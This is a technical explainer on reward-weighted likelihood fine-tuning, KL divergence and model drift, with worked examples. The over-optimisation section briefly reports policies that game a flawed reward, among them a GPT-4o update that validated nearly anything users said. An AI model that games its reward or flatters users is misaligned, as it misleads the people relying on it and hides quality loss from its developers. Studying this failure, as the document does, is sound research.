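# Reward-weighted likelihood fine-tuning and how close it keeps a model to its base

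## Fine-tuning on a reward, and the ways a model can drift

Reward-weighted likelihood fine-tuning adapts a generative model, such as a chatbot or an image generator, to some measure of quality. The developer draws outputs from the model, scores each one, and then trains the model to make each output more likely in proportion to its score. The method needs little more than ordinary training code, so it is simpler to run than reinforcement learning, its main alternative. It is also reputed to keep the model close to its base, because the model imitates only its own better outputs, but whether it does depends largely on what "close" means.

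### Models, likelihoods and rewards

A generative model assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible output y, given a prompt x. A language model builds y out of tokens (words or pieces of words), and π(y|x) is the product of each token's probability given the prompt and the tokens before it. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 make a sequence with probability 0.02. Over hundreds of tokens these products become very small, so people work with the logarithm, called the log-likelihood, which is about −3.9 for this sequence. The standard training loss is the negative log-likelihood, here about 3.9, which is low when the model gives the output a high probability.

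The base model, π0, is the model before the fine-tuning in question. It may have only been pre-trained, or it may have already learned to follow instructions. Fine-tuning changes a copy of the base model called the policy, π, a term from reinforcement learning. The two are identical when training starts.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on a fixed set of prompts and outputs by lowering the average negative log-likelihood of those outputs. Every example has equal weight, and the model learns to imitate all of them.

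A reward adds a number r(x, y) that rates how good an output is. Sometimes the number comes from a model trained on human judgements. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, had people mark about 27,500 images from the generator Stable Diffusion as good or bad matches to prompts that asked for a certain number, colour or background. They then trained a small network to predict the marks. On prompts it had not seen, the network agreed with the human labellers about 80% of the time, which makes it useful but fallible. In other cases the number comes from a program that compares the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or runs code the model has written. Such automatic checks are rarely wrong about what they test, but they don't measure any other quality of the output.

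In policy-gradient reinforcement learning, the policy generates several outputs for a prompt, and the reward scores them. The algorithm compares each output's score with the others for the same prompt to get its "advantage". A training step raises the log-probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one, and the updated policy generates the next batch. Samples from the current policy are on-policy data, so samples from the base model stop being on-policy once training changes the policy. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that this loss differs from the supervised one in where the samples come from and in whether some of them have a negative coefficient. The common form of reward-weighted fine-tuning resembles supervised fine-tuning in both respects, since it uses samples from the base model and no negative weights.

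### Distance between two models

The usual measure of how far a policy has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) ),

which is the average, over outputs drawn from P, of how much more probable P makes them than Q does. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Swapping P and Q generally changes the answer, sometimes enormously.

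Take a prompt with just two possible outputs, A and B: say, a dog facing left and a dog facing right.

| Base model (A / B) | Policy (A / B) | KL(π‖π0) | KL(π0‖π) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 90% / 10% | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 50% / 50% | 99% / 1% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 50% / 50% | 100% / 0% | 0.69 | infinite |
| 99% / 1% | 50% / 50% | 1.61 | 0.64 |

In the third row, the policy has stopped drawing right-facing dogs (B). KL(π‖π0) averages over the policy's own outputs, which no longer include B, so it is only log 2, about 0.69. KL(π0‖π) averages over the base model's outputs. Half of those are B, to which the policy now gives no probability, so the sum diverges. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training image generators, gives the general rule that an outcome the policy drops adds nothing to KL(π‖π0) and an unbounded amount to KL(π0‖π). In the fourth row, the policy has instead started producing something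 the base model almost never did, and KL(π‖π0) is the larger number.

KL(π‖π0) is large when the policy produces things the base model would rarely produce, and KL(π0‖π) is large when the policy no longer produces things the base model did. Which one a developer should keep small depends on the task. In the maths experiments of *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), a penalty on KL(π‖π0) worked better than one on KL(π0‖π), probably because penalizing KL(π0‖π) kept the outputs more varied than maths problems require. For generating stories, the penalty on KL(π0‖π) might well work better.

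Practitioners estimate KL divergence from samples rather than by summing over every possible text. To estimate KL(π‖π0), they sample outputs from the policy, look up the log-probability that the policy and the base model each give them, and average the difference, as Lambert describes in *Regularization*, a chapter of an online textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback. Estimating KL(π0‖π) requires samples from the base model.

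The names "forward" and "reverse" KL can mislead because papers define them relative to a target, which is often something other than the base model. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the forward divergence, KL(data‖π), which pushes the policy to cover everything in the training data but does nothing to preserve abilities of the base model that the data leave out. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports experiments in which supervised fine-tuning caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning, and discusses why its "covering" objective might suggest the opposite.

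KL alone also can't establish whether a change to a policy is harmful, because that depends on what changed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) points out that changes unrelated to the reward can produce a large KL, while a tiny, well-targeted change can alter the policy's behaviour a lot and add little KL.

### Four kinds of drift

Fine-tuning is meant to change a model, but it can also cause at least four kinds of unwanted change. These have different causes, and a method that works well against one kind can do nothing to prevent another.

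A policy overfits a small sample when it learns the particular outputs or prompts in its training set instead of what made the outputs good. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the human-labelled images alone, the average reward on test prompts rose from 0.43 to 0.69, but the images got visibly worse. Their Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real photographs (lower is better), rose from 13.97 to 26.59. This is a blunt measure because almost any change in the images will move it. The more usual test is the gap between performance on the training set and on held-out problems. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model by reinforcement learning for 20 passes through one set of problems. After the fifth pass,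 its success rate on those problems climbed from 68.69% to 77.06%, while accuracy on held-out problems stayed near 72%. The training was on-policy, so the model overfitted the problems even though it generated new outputs on each pass.

Over-optimisation is caused by flaws in the reward, so more samples will not help. The policy learns to produce outputs that score well for reasons other than quality, and the measured reward keeps rising after quality has stopped improving. Lambert's *Lecture 9* gives an example from a deployed product. In April 2025 OpenAI shipped an update to GPT-4o that made it validate nearly anything a user told it, and withdrew the update three days later. The training run had looked healthy on OpenAI's own metrics.

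To measure over-optimisation one needs a second judge that training has not touched. Gao and colleagues let a large reward model stand in for human opinion (the "gold" reward), trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, and optimised policies against the small ones. Plotted against KL(π‖π0), the gold reward first rose and then fell. How far a policy can safely go depends on how much preference data stands behind the reward, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) accordingly treats the permissible KL as a function of the number of human comparisons. With images the second judge can be another automatic score. *PRDP* (2024) reports on generators trained to raise an aesthetic score that takes in only the picture and ignores the prompt. Without a KL penalty, the pictures stopped matching their prompts, and two text–image scores that had played no part in training showed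 it. (Lambert also uses "over-optimization" more loosely, for any loss of performance outside the training distribution after too much learning from a reward. That runs it together with forgetting, which can happen when the reward is perfect.)

The third row of the table shows a small example of lost diversity. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, drew 16 outputs per prompt from successive versions of Olmo 3, an open family of language models, and computed the Vendi score, which estimates how many of the 16 are really different. Across 15 tasks, the score fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the finished models. For short stories it fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, though a language-model judge preferred the later versions' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

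Some of such a loss in variety is desirable, because training removes wrong answers, which also vary. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the drop remained among correct answers, using tasks with checkable answers. It was 38% on one set of programming problems and 83% on a test of following formatting instructions. Fine-tuning also does not always reduce a model's variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models started out more varied than the target data and others less varied, and that supervised fine-tuning moved both towards the target.

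For maths and code, the common measure is Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, training from the fifth pass over the data to the twentieth raised Pass@1 on two harder benchmarks only slightly, from 37.3% to 37.7%. It cut Pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%, so the model could solve fewer of the problems within 256 attempts.

Forgetting is loss of performance on tasks other than the one being trained. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), models fine-tuned on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, scored lower on safety and helpfulness the further they had moved from their starting point in KL. Larger models lost less. The standard way to measure forgetting is to run unrelated benchmarks before and after fine-tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues used six for language models, covering general knowledge,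 common sense, truthfulness, instruction following and programming. They found that KL(π0‖π), computed only on prompts from the new task, predicts forgetting on old tasks, with an R² of 0.96 in a toy problem with images of digits and 0.71 in language models.

### Two remedies, and the question between them

KL-penalised reinforcement learning maximises the policy's expected reward minus β times KL(π‖π0), its distance from the base model. At β = 0.1, one more unit of KL must therefore add at least 0.1 to the expected reward to avoid lowering the objective. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard reason for the penalty, that a policy which maximises a learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. *DPOK* (2023), an early application to image generators, adds the concern that the model will lose skill it had at the start. However, *RL with KL penalties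 is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) notes that staying close to the base model almost always reduces the reward, and by 2026 several prominent language-model recipes had dropped the penalty. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, names those of GLM-5 and Kimi, and observes that automatic checks are much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models are.

The other remedy is supervised fine-tuning on sampled outputs, usually drawn from the base model, with each output's loss multiplied by a weight computed from its reward. If the weight is 1 for outputs that pass a test and 0 for the rest, this amounts to filtering out the failures and training on what remains. A developer can stop after one round or repeat the process with new samples from the updated policy. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) observes that repeating it makes the procedure a form of online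 reinforcement learning. The loss contains no KL term and no β.

For image generators that absence is convenient. Most of them are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps, and the probability of the finished image is intractable. According to Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, people therefore either leave the KL penalty out, which makes large-scale training unstable, or apply it to every denoising step, which gives poorer results. They argue that fine-tuning on filtered samples "can implicitly perform KL regularized reward maximization", with a reshaped reward. Keramati, Kirchen and colleagues (2025), in *A Reward-Directed Diffusion Framework for Generative Design Optimization*, rely on a similar idea for ship hulls and airfoils. They write down an objective with a KL term,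 meant to keep the fine-tuned model similar to the pre-trained one, and then train with reward-weighted likelihood. (They also advertise designs that go beyond the training data, which sits a little oddly with closeness, although part of that comes from extra guidance at sampling time.)

Lee and colleagues, who used the method on Stable Diffusion, were less confident in it. They added a second loss on pre-training images to limit overfitting, and thought reinforcement learning with a KL penalty might work better.

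If reward weighting by itself keeps a model close to its base, the obvious explanation is that the samples come from the base model, so an output it never produces can never receive any weight. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that mixing text the model had generated into the training data reduced forgetting as well as mixing in the original pre-training data did, which lends this some support. But that text was there to represent everything the model had learned in pre-training, whereas reward-weighted samples usually come from the prompts of one task, and the weights favour some over others. Training a model to imitate outputs does not guarantee that it stays close to its base. The Olmo 3 models that Karouzos and colleagues studied lost 62% of their semantic diversity in a stage of supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of two other models, while versions trained by reinforcement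 learning straight from the base kept 93%.

The model might also stay close to its base because the weights differ little from one sample to the next, because of added terms like the one Lee and colleagues used, or because training stops early. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) points out that filtering trains on a finite pool of samples, which the policy can overfit. If the weighting keeps the model near its base, the model should still be there after a long training run, but if it has stayed close only because runs were short, it will keep moving for as long as training continues.

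## The reward-weighted loss and the distribution it aims at

A long training run moves a model towards the minimum of its loss. For the reward-weighted loss, that minimum has an exact formula involving only the weights and the model that produced the samples. One can use this formula to calculate, before training, how far from the base an ideal run would end.

### The algorithm and its origins

In its simplest form the method has four steps:

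1. For each prompt x, draw outputs y from the base model.
2. Score each output with the reward r(x, y).
3. Turn each score into a weight w(x, y) of zero or more. The weight can be the reward itself, an exponential of it, or 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
4. Train a copy of the base model to minimise the average of −w(x, y) · log π(y|x) over the samples.

Giving a sample weight 2 has the same effect as including it twice with weight 1. The samples and weights stay fixed during step 4, so a developer can compute them once and pass them to an ordinary fine-tuning program. Diffusion models need a substitute for log π(y|x), which is intractable for a finished image. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) applies the weights to individual denoising steps. For each step, the log-likelihood reduces to a squared error, and the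 weighted loss looks much like the original pre-training loss.

The idea is much older than today's generative models. Dayan and Hinton (1997), in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, analysed a learning rule that Hinton had proposed in 1989. They proved that under certain conditions it raises the mean reward, even when it changes the parameters a great deal. Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, extended the approach to robot arms. The arm tries motor commands with some random variation and scores each one. It then refits its controller by weighted least squares, weighting each attempt by its reward, transformed to be positive. In simulation, a three-joint arm learned to follow a path accurately after about two hours of training, and a seven-joint arm after about six. Peters and Schaal ruled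 out random search partly because its solutions can be too arbitrary to run on a real robot.

Peng, Kumar and colleagues adapted the method to neural networks in *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (2019). Their weight is exp(A/β), where A is an action's advantage over the average reward in the same situation and β sets how strongly the weights favour high scores. On a simulated running task, their version reached an average score of 9,136, against 1,400 for plain reward-weighted regression. When they removed one component at a time, performance depended most on subtracting the average and on reusing samples from earlier rounds.

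Their derivation limits how far the new policy may move from the policy that collected the data. They estimate the improvement from situations the old policy visited, and this estimate is good only if the two policies behave alike. Training started from a random policy, so the limit was not needed to preserve existing abilities. Later work used the same mathematics to protect a valuable pre-trained model. For example, *Simplify RLHF as Reward-Weighted SFT* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies exponential weights to language models, partly to avoid running several models together, as conventional reinforcement learning must.

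### Deriving the target

Take a single prompt, so that x can drop out of the notation. Averaged over samples from the base model, the loss is

L(π) = −Σ π0(y) · w(y) · log π(y).

Let Z be the mean weight, Σ π0(y) · w(y), and define

q*(y) = π0(y) · w(y) / Z.

Dividing by Z makes the values sum to one, so q* is a probability distribution. Substituting Z · q*(y) for π0(y) · w(y) in the loss gives

L(π) = −Z · Σ q*(y) · log π(y) = Z · [ KL(q*‖π) + H(q*) ],

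where H(q*) = −Σ q*(y) · log q*(y) is the entropy of q*, a measure of how spread out it is. Neither Z nor H(q*) depends on the policy, so training can reduce only KL(q*‖π), which reaches zero when π equals q*. This makes q* the target distribution: the place where training would end with unlimited samples and a model flexible enough to represent any distribution. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, derive the same formula for problems in which an action also affects later rewards. The expected total reward then takes the place of the weight.

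Suppose the base model has four possible outputs, A to D, and the weight is simply the reward.

| Output | Base probability | Reward | Product | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.100 | 0.230 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.150 | 0.345 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.135 | 0.310 |
| D | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.050 | 0.115 |

The products sum to 0.435, which is both Z and the base model's mean reward. Dividing each product by 0.435 gives the target distribution. Output D has the highest reward, and its probability more than doubles, but it remains the least likely output because the base model seldom produces it. The mean reward under the target is 0.613.

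When training starts, the policy equals the base and the loss is 0.656. The lowest possible loss is 0.573, when the policy equals the target. The difference, 0.083, is Z × KL(q*‖π0). Since Z is 0.435, the KL divergence of the target from the base is 0.191 nats (the unit of KL when using natural logarithms).

The size of the improvement also has a simple formula. When the weight is the reward, the target's mean reward is the average of r² under the base divided by the average of r, which equals

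mean reward + (variance of the reward) / (mean reward).

Here the variance is 0.077, and dividing it by 0.435 gives the rise of 0.178. If every output had the same reward, the variance would be zero and the target would be the base model itself. Štrupl and colleagues prove more generally that an exact update never lowers the expected reward, and raises it wherever the sampled actions differ in value.

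### How far the target can be from the base

An output that the base never produces has π0(y) = 0, so its target probability is zero whatever its reward. For the other outputs, the ratio q*(y)/π0(y) is w(y)/Z. No output can become more likely by a factor greater than the largest weight divided by the mean weight, which in the example is 1/0.435, or 2.3. Averaging the logarithm of that ratio over the target gives

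KL(q*‖π0) = Σ q*(y) · log( w(y)/Z ) ≤ log( max w / mean w ).

The limit is 0.832 nats in the example, well above the actual 0.191. Because the logarithm is concave, there is a second limit, log(1 + variance of w / Z²), which is 0.342. Weights that vary little compared with their mean therefore keep the target near the base. This holds for any number of training steps, since the target is where training ends.

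With filtering, the mean weight is the pass rate p, and every output that passes becomes more likely by the same factor, 1/p. KL(q*‖π0) is therefore −log p. A filter that passes half the samples moves the target 0.69 nats from the base, one that passes a tenth moves it 2.3, and one that passes a thousandth moves it 6.9. The divergence grows slowly as the pass rate falls, but it has no upper bound.

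These limits apply to the target, and a trained network can differ from its target in ways that barely raise the loss. Because the network generalises from its samples, it may also raise the probability of outputs that were not among them. Suppose there is a fifth output, E, with a base probability of one in a million, and the policy gives E a probability of 5% and divides the other 95% among A to D in the target's proportions. The loss is then only 0.022 above its minimum, but KL(π‖π0) is about 0.67 instead of 0.19, because the policy regularly produces E and the base almost never does. The loss rises so little because it contains KL(q*‖π), which is an average over the target's outputs, and E is almost never one of those.

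### Filtering and the closest model that always passes

Suppose a developer wants a model whose outputs always pass a test. Any distribution q that puts all its probability on passing outputs will do, and there may be many. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the filtered base model has the smallest KL(q‖π0) among them.

Let p be the base model's pass rate, which must be above zero, and let F be the filtered base. Then F(y) = π0(y)/p for passing outputs and zero for the rest. Now take any distribution q that always passes. Wherever q has some probability, π0(y) = p · F(y), so

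KL(q‖π0) = Σ q(y) · log( q(y) / (p · F(y)) ) = KL(q‖F) − log p.

The last term is the same for every q. The first is zero when q equals F and positive otherwise, so F is closer to the base than any other distribution that always passes.

In the four-output example, if the test requires a reward of at least 0.9, only C and D pass, and the pass rate is 0.2. Filtering keeps the base model's three-to-one ratio of C to D, so their probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25, at a distance of 1.61 nats from the base. The distance would be 1.75 nats for an even split between C and D, 1.90 for always producing C, and 3.00 for always producing D.

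The result holds only for KL(q‖π0). KL(π0‖q) is infinite for every distribution q that always passes, including the filtered base, because q gives zero probability to the base model's failures. A real network never assigns a probability of exactly zero, so KL(π0‖π) is finite for a trained policy π, but it grows as the failures disappear. In the example, a policy that keeps the base model's proportions among the passing outputs and among the failing ones has a KL(π0‖π) of about 3.2 nats when 1% of its outputs fail and about 6.9 nats when 0.01% fail. Its KL(π‖π0) levels off at 1.61 nats.

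This matters because KL(π0‖π) predicted forgetting better than KL(π‖π0) in the experiments of Shenfeld and colleagues. The difference was small, however. In their toy problem with images of digits, R² was 0.96 for KL(π0‖π) and 0.93 for KL(π‖π0).

The same toy problem let them test whether the closest correct distribution is also a good one to train on. A small network had to show whether a handwritten digit was even or odd by naming any digit of the right parity, so an image of a 6 could correctly get the answer 2. They fine-tuned some copies on arbitrary correct labels, such as 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. Another group got labels from the always-correct distribution closest to the base. At a given accuracy, that group forgot less about a separate task, classifying pictures of clothing, than even the networks trained by reinforcement learning. The arbitrary labels caused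 the most forgetting. If the base network had spread its answers evenly over the five even digits, always answering 0 would put it log 5, or 1.61 nats, from the base, while the closest correct distribution would hardly differ from the base at all. (Their appendix defines the closest distribution by minimising KL(π0‖q), which is infinite for every candidate whenever the base makes any errors. Leaving out the infinite terms gives the filtered base again, so the slip probably changes nothing.)

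### Choosing the weights

The weights determine which distribution training aims at, though the code for the loss is the same for any weights. The table gives this target distribution for several choices of weights in the four-output example. The mean reward is always on the original scale.

| Weight | A | B | C | D | Mean reward | KL(q*‖π0) | KL(π0‖q*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the base model) | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.435 | 0 | 0 |
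| r | 0.230 | 0.345 | 0.310 | 0.115 | 0.613 | 0.191 | 0.196 |
| r + 1 | 0.418 | 0.314 | 0.199 | 0.070 | 0.489 | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| r − 0.2 | 0 | 0.383 | 0.447 | 0.170 | 0.764 | 0.790 | infinite |
| exp(r/0.5) | 0.263 | 0.287 | 0.320 | 0.130 | 0.614 | 0.185 | 0.173 |
| exp(r/0.1) | 0.002 | 0.019 | 0.514 | 0.466 | 0.938 | 1.611 | 3.419 |
| 1 if r ≥ 0.9, else 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.925 | 1.609 | infinite |

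When raw rewards are used as weights, adding a constant to all of them changes the target. Adding 1 to every reward makes the target a mixture of 30% of the original target and 70% of the base model, and most of the improvement disappears. Subtracting 0.2 has the opposite effect and removes output A altogether. Multiplying every reward by the same number doesn't change the target, because the factor cancels in the division by Z.

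For a test score or a pass rate, zero has a clear meaning, so this may not be a problem. Reward models trained on human comparisons have no natural zero. Du and colleagues give the usual training loss for such models, which depends only on the difference between the scores of the preferred and the rejected response. Two reward models that differ by a constant fit the human judgements equally well, yet raw weighting would send a policy to different places. (A shift can also be deliberate. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) both show that lowering the baseline in a related loss adds imitation of the model that produced the samples.)

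With exponential weights, exp(r/β), by contrast, adding a constant to the reward has no effect, because it multiplies every weight by the same factor, which cancels. Doubling the reward has the same effect as halving β. The weights are always positive, so they also work with negative rewards. People choose them mainly because they have the same target distribution as KL-penalised reinforcement learning. At β = 0.1, the exponential target is about as far from the base as the filtered target in KL(q*‖π0), but it has a higher mean reward and a finite KL(π0‖q*).

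A small β makes the weights extremely uneven. At β = 0.1, one sample of D counts as much as 2,981 samples of A, so a few high-reward samples can dominate a training batch. Peng and colleagues found that very large weights occasionally made the gradients explode, so they capped the weights. The cap also lowers the limit on KL(q*‖π0), because that limit depends on the largest weight.

Exponential weights can also favour an output with erratic scores over one with a higher average score. If the same output can get different scores, as it might from human raters, its probability in the target distribution depends on its average weight. With raw rewards, that weight is proportional to its average score. With exponential weights at β = 0.1, an output that scores 0 or 1 with equal chance has an average weight of about 11,000, while one that always scores 0.6 has a weight of 403. Peters and Schaal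 wanted their transformation to leave the best policy unchanged, and thought an increasing function with a few further properties was enough. Štrupl and colleagues show that it isn't, so they restrict their own proof to linear transformations.

The weights also affect how much each prompt counts. Over many prompts, the loss is the average of Z(x) · KL(q*‖π) plus a constant, where Z(x) is the mean weight for prompt x. A fully flexible model could match the target on every prompt, so Z(x) would not matter. A real network can't match them all, so training favors a closer fit on prompts with a large Z(x). *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) states that with raw rewards, each prompt counts in proportion to its expected reward. With filtering, a problem that the base model solves 90% of the time gets 90 times the weight of one it solves 1% of the time, so training concentrates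 on problems the base model already solves often.

Exponential weights can make this much worse. If one prompt's rewards are all 0.5 higher than another's, at β = 0.1 it gets e⁵, or about 148, times the weight. Replacing the reward with the advantage, so that the weight is exp(A/β), removes this difference. The target for each prompt doesn't change, because subtracting the prompt's average reward multiplies all its weights by the same constant. The advantage therefore helps only when a model has to divide its capacity between situations, which is presumably why subtracting the average made such a difference to Peng and colleagues' neural networks.

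With samples from a fixed model, the loss has no minimum if the weight is the advantage itself, which is negative for poor outputs and so pushes the model away from them. In the example, subtracting the mean reward of 0.435 gives weights of −0.235, 0.065, 0.465 and 0.565. Their average under the base is zero, so Z is zero and q* does not exist. The loss now contains the term 0.1175 · log π(A), which falls without limit as π(A) approaches zero. Each tenfold cut in the probability of A lowers the loss by another 0.27.

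Du and colleagues cite this lack of a lower bound as a reason to keep all weights positive. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes how the scores from which the network computes its probabilities go towards minus infinity and its behaviour eventually degenerates. On-policy training largely avoids this, because the policy produces A less often as A becomes less probable, until A drops out of the samples. With a fixed set of samples, A stays in the training data however improbable it becomes.

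Using only positive weights also limits each update, argues *SIFR* (2026), a paper on flow models, which are closely related to diffusion models, because it gives no explicit signal to move away from poor samples. Poor outputs still lose probability in the exact target because the total must be one. A, for example, falls from 0.5 to 0.23 with no negative weight. But a network trained on a finite sample learns only which outputs to favour, and which others lose probability depends on how it generalises. *RIFT* (2026) starts from the signed loss and tries to keep the information in poor samples without the instability. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* questions the simplest remedies. Stopping early, lowering the baseline or adding a KL penalty can all prevent a collapse, but they do so by ignoring some or all of the negative samples.

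### The samples set the anchor

Nothing in the derivation requires the samples to come from the base model. If some other source μ produced them, the target is

q*(y) = μ(y) · w(y) / Z,

with Z now the mean weight under μ. All the limits on distance still hold, but they limit the distance from μ. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) states the general rule: the source of the samples determines which outputs are possible, the weights spread probability over them, and the product of the two fixes the target before optimisation begins.

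Suppose a stronger model produces A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.80, and a developer weights its samples by their raw rewards. The target has a mean reward of 0.968, much higher than before. It lies only 0.03 nats from the stronger model but 2.3 nats from the base. If the stronger model also produced outputs to which the base assigns zero probability, KL(q*‖π0) would be infinite.

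In practice, the training samples often come from a different model than the one being fine-tuned. For maths problems, Shenfeld and colleagues sampled up to 16 solutions per problem from DeepSeek R1, a large reasoning model, kept one that reached the right answer, and fine-tuned a much smaller model, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, on the results. Their lemma applies to this kind of filtering, but it guarantees closeness to DeepSeek R1 rather than to Qwen.

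In principle, a developer can make the base the anchor again by multiplying each weight by π0(y)/μ(y), which cancels μ. This requires the probability of each sample under both models, and it can't recover outputs that μ never produces. The ratios can also be very uneven. In the example with the stronger model, a sample of A would count 160 times as much as a sample of D before the rewards were applied. For a long text, the ratio is a product of hundreds of per-token ratios, so it can vary far more.

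A mistake about where the samples came from can remove almost all of the reward gained from training. Du and colleagues' final formula multiplies the exponential weight by π0(y|x). This gives their intended target if the responses are sampled uniformly from all possible outputs, as they assume. If the responses came from the base model instead, its probabilities would count twice. In the four-output example with β = 0.5, the target's mean reward would then fall from 0.614 to 0.438, barely above the base model's 0.435.

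When a diffusion model is fine-tuned, the training target can stay tied to the pre-trained model even as the policy changes. In the algorithm that Uehara and colleagues describe, the current policy removes the first part of the noise, then the pre-trained model takes the next step and finishes the image. The loss applies to that next step. The current policy therefore affects only which partly denoised images appear in training, and the target for each step is still a reweighting of the pre-trained model. They expect the method to preserve the pre-trained model's characteristics, and recommend it mainly when the reward is itself learned from data. They think it is less suitable when the reward is accurate, because the model may fail to reach outputs that score much higher than those it was trained on.

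Peng and colleagues used an anchor, μ, that changed during training. They trained on a store of the 50,000 most recent samples and added about 2,000 from the current policy each round, so μ was a mixture of roughly the last 25 policies. A larger store made training steadier but slower, because the mixture changed less from round to round. Once the earliest samples had left the store, the loss no longer tied the policy to the one it had started from.

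## How the loss relates to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

With exponential weights, the reward-weighted loss has the same target distribution as KL-penalised reinforcement learning, even though it has no penalty term. With any other weights, its target is the optimum of KL-penalised reinforcement learning for a transformed reward. The two methods fit the model to the target differently, which affects the result whenever the model can't match the target exactly.

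### The optimum of the penalised objective

For a single prompt, KL-penalised reinforcement learning maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · KL(π‖π0).

To find the best policy, define

π*(y) = π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z again makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β · log(π*(y)/π0(y)) + β · log Z. If we put this in place of the reward in J, the π0 terms cancel and leave

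J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π*).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the optimum, and it is also the target of the reward-weighted loss when the weights are exp(r/β).

In the four-output example, the exponential target with β = 0.5 has a mean reward of 0.614 and a divergence of 0.185 nats from the base. The objective J is 0.614 − 0.5 × 0.185, or 0.522, up from 0.435 for the base model. Using the raw rewards as weights gives a mean reward of 0.613 and a divergence of 0.191 nats, so J is slightly lower, at 0.517.

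It always wins this comparison. Take any distribution q with the same mean reward as π*. Since π* maximises J and the reward terms are equal, q must have at least as large a penalty. The algebra also gives the exact difference:

KL(q‖π0) = KL(π*‖π0) + KL(q‖π*).

Exponential weights therefore achieve a given mean reward with the smallest possible KL(q‖π0). To match the linear target's mean reward of 0.613, they would need about 0.182 nats instead of 0.191. Using raw rewards as weights thus gives about 5% more divergence than necessary here, which seems too small to worry about.

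The result depends on using KL(q‖π0) as the penalty. If the penalty is KL(π0‖q), a similar argument gives weights of the form 1/(c − r), where c is a constant above the highest reward. In the example, at a mean reward of 0.614, KL(π0‖q) is 0.166 with these weights and 0.173 with exponential weights. So a developer who cares most about what the base model used to produce has no particular reason to prefer exponential weights, though again the difference is small.

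### Every set of weights corresponds to a reward

If the weights are some other function w(y), they can be written as w = exp(β · log w / β), so the target π0 · w / Z is the optimum of KL-penalised reinforcement learning with the reward β · log w. Using the raw reward r as the weight is therefore equivalent to using log r as the reward with β = 1. The logarithm stretches differences among poor outputs and compresses them among good ones. The two targets in the example are nearly the same because, between A and D, log r rises by 1.61 and r/0.5 rises by 1.60.

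Filtering corresponds to a reward of 0 for a pass and minus infinity for a fail. If the reward is instead 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the penalised optimum keeps some failures, because it multiplies the odds of passing by exp(1/β). If the base model passes 20% of the time, the optimum passes about 65% of the time at β = 0.5 and 99.98% at β = 0.1. As β goes to zero, the optimum approaches filtering, and the passing outputs keep their relative probabilities from the base model because they all have the same reward.

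Rejection sampling can also produce exact samples from the optimum, π*, without any training. Anil and colleagues restate this standard result, in which one draws an output from the base model and accepts it with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward. In the example at β = 0.5, this procedure accepts every D, 82% of Cs, 37% of Bs and 20% of As, which is 38% of all samples. At β = 0.1 it accepts only 11% of samples, and the rate can be far lower with realistic rewards and a small β.

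Practical methods therefore tend to accept a fixed fraction, such as the best K out of M samples. Anil and colleagues prove that the accepted samples still follow the optimum of a KL-penalised problem, in which the reward is β times the logarithm of an output's chance of acceptance. The transformed reward never decreases as the original one increases. If the method keeps the better of two samples, for example, it is β · log F, where F is the fraction of the base model's outputs that score lower. (For the best of M the multiplier is M − 1. They write M at one point, but their general formula gives M − 1.)

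If no samples tie, the best of M follows a distribution whose KL divergence from the base is log M − (M − 1)/M, whatever the reward measures. That is 0.64 nats for the best of 4 and 1.84 for the best of 16. Keeping the top-scoring quarter of all samples discards the same share as best-of-4, but gives a larger divergence of log 4, or 1.39 nats. Best-of-4 stays closer to the base because it sometimes keeps a mediocre output that beat three worse ones.

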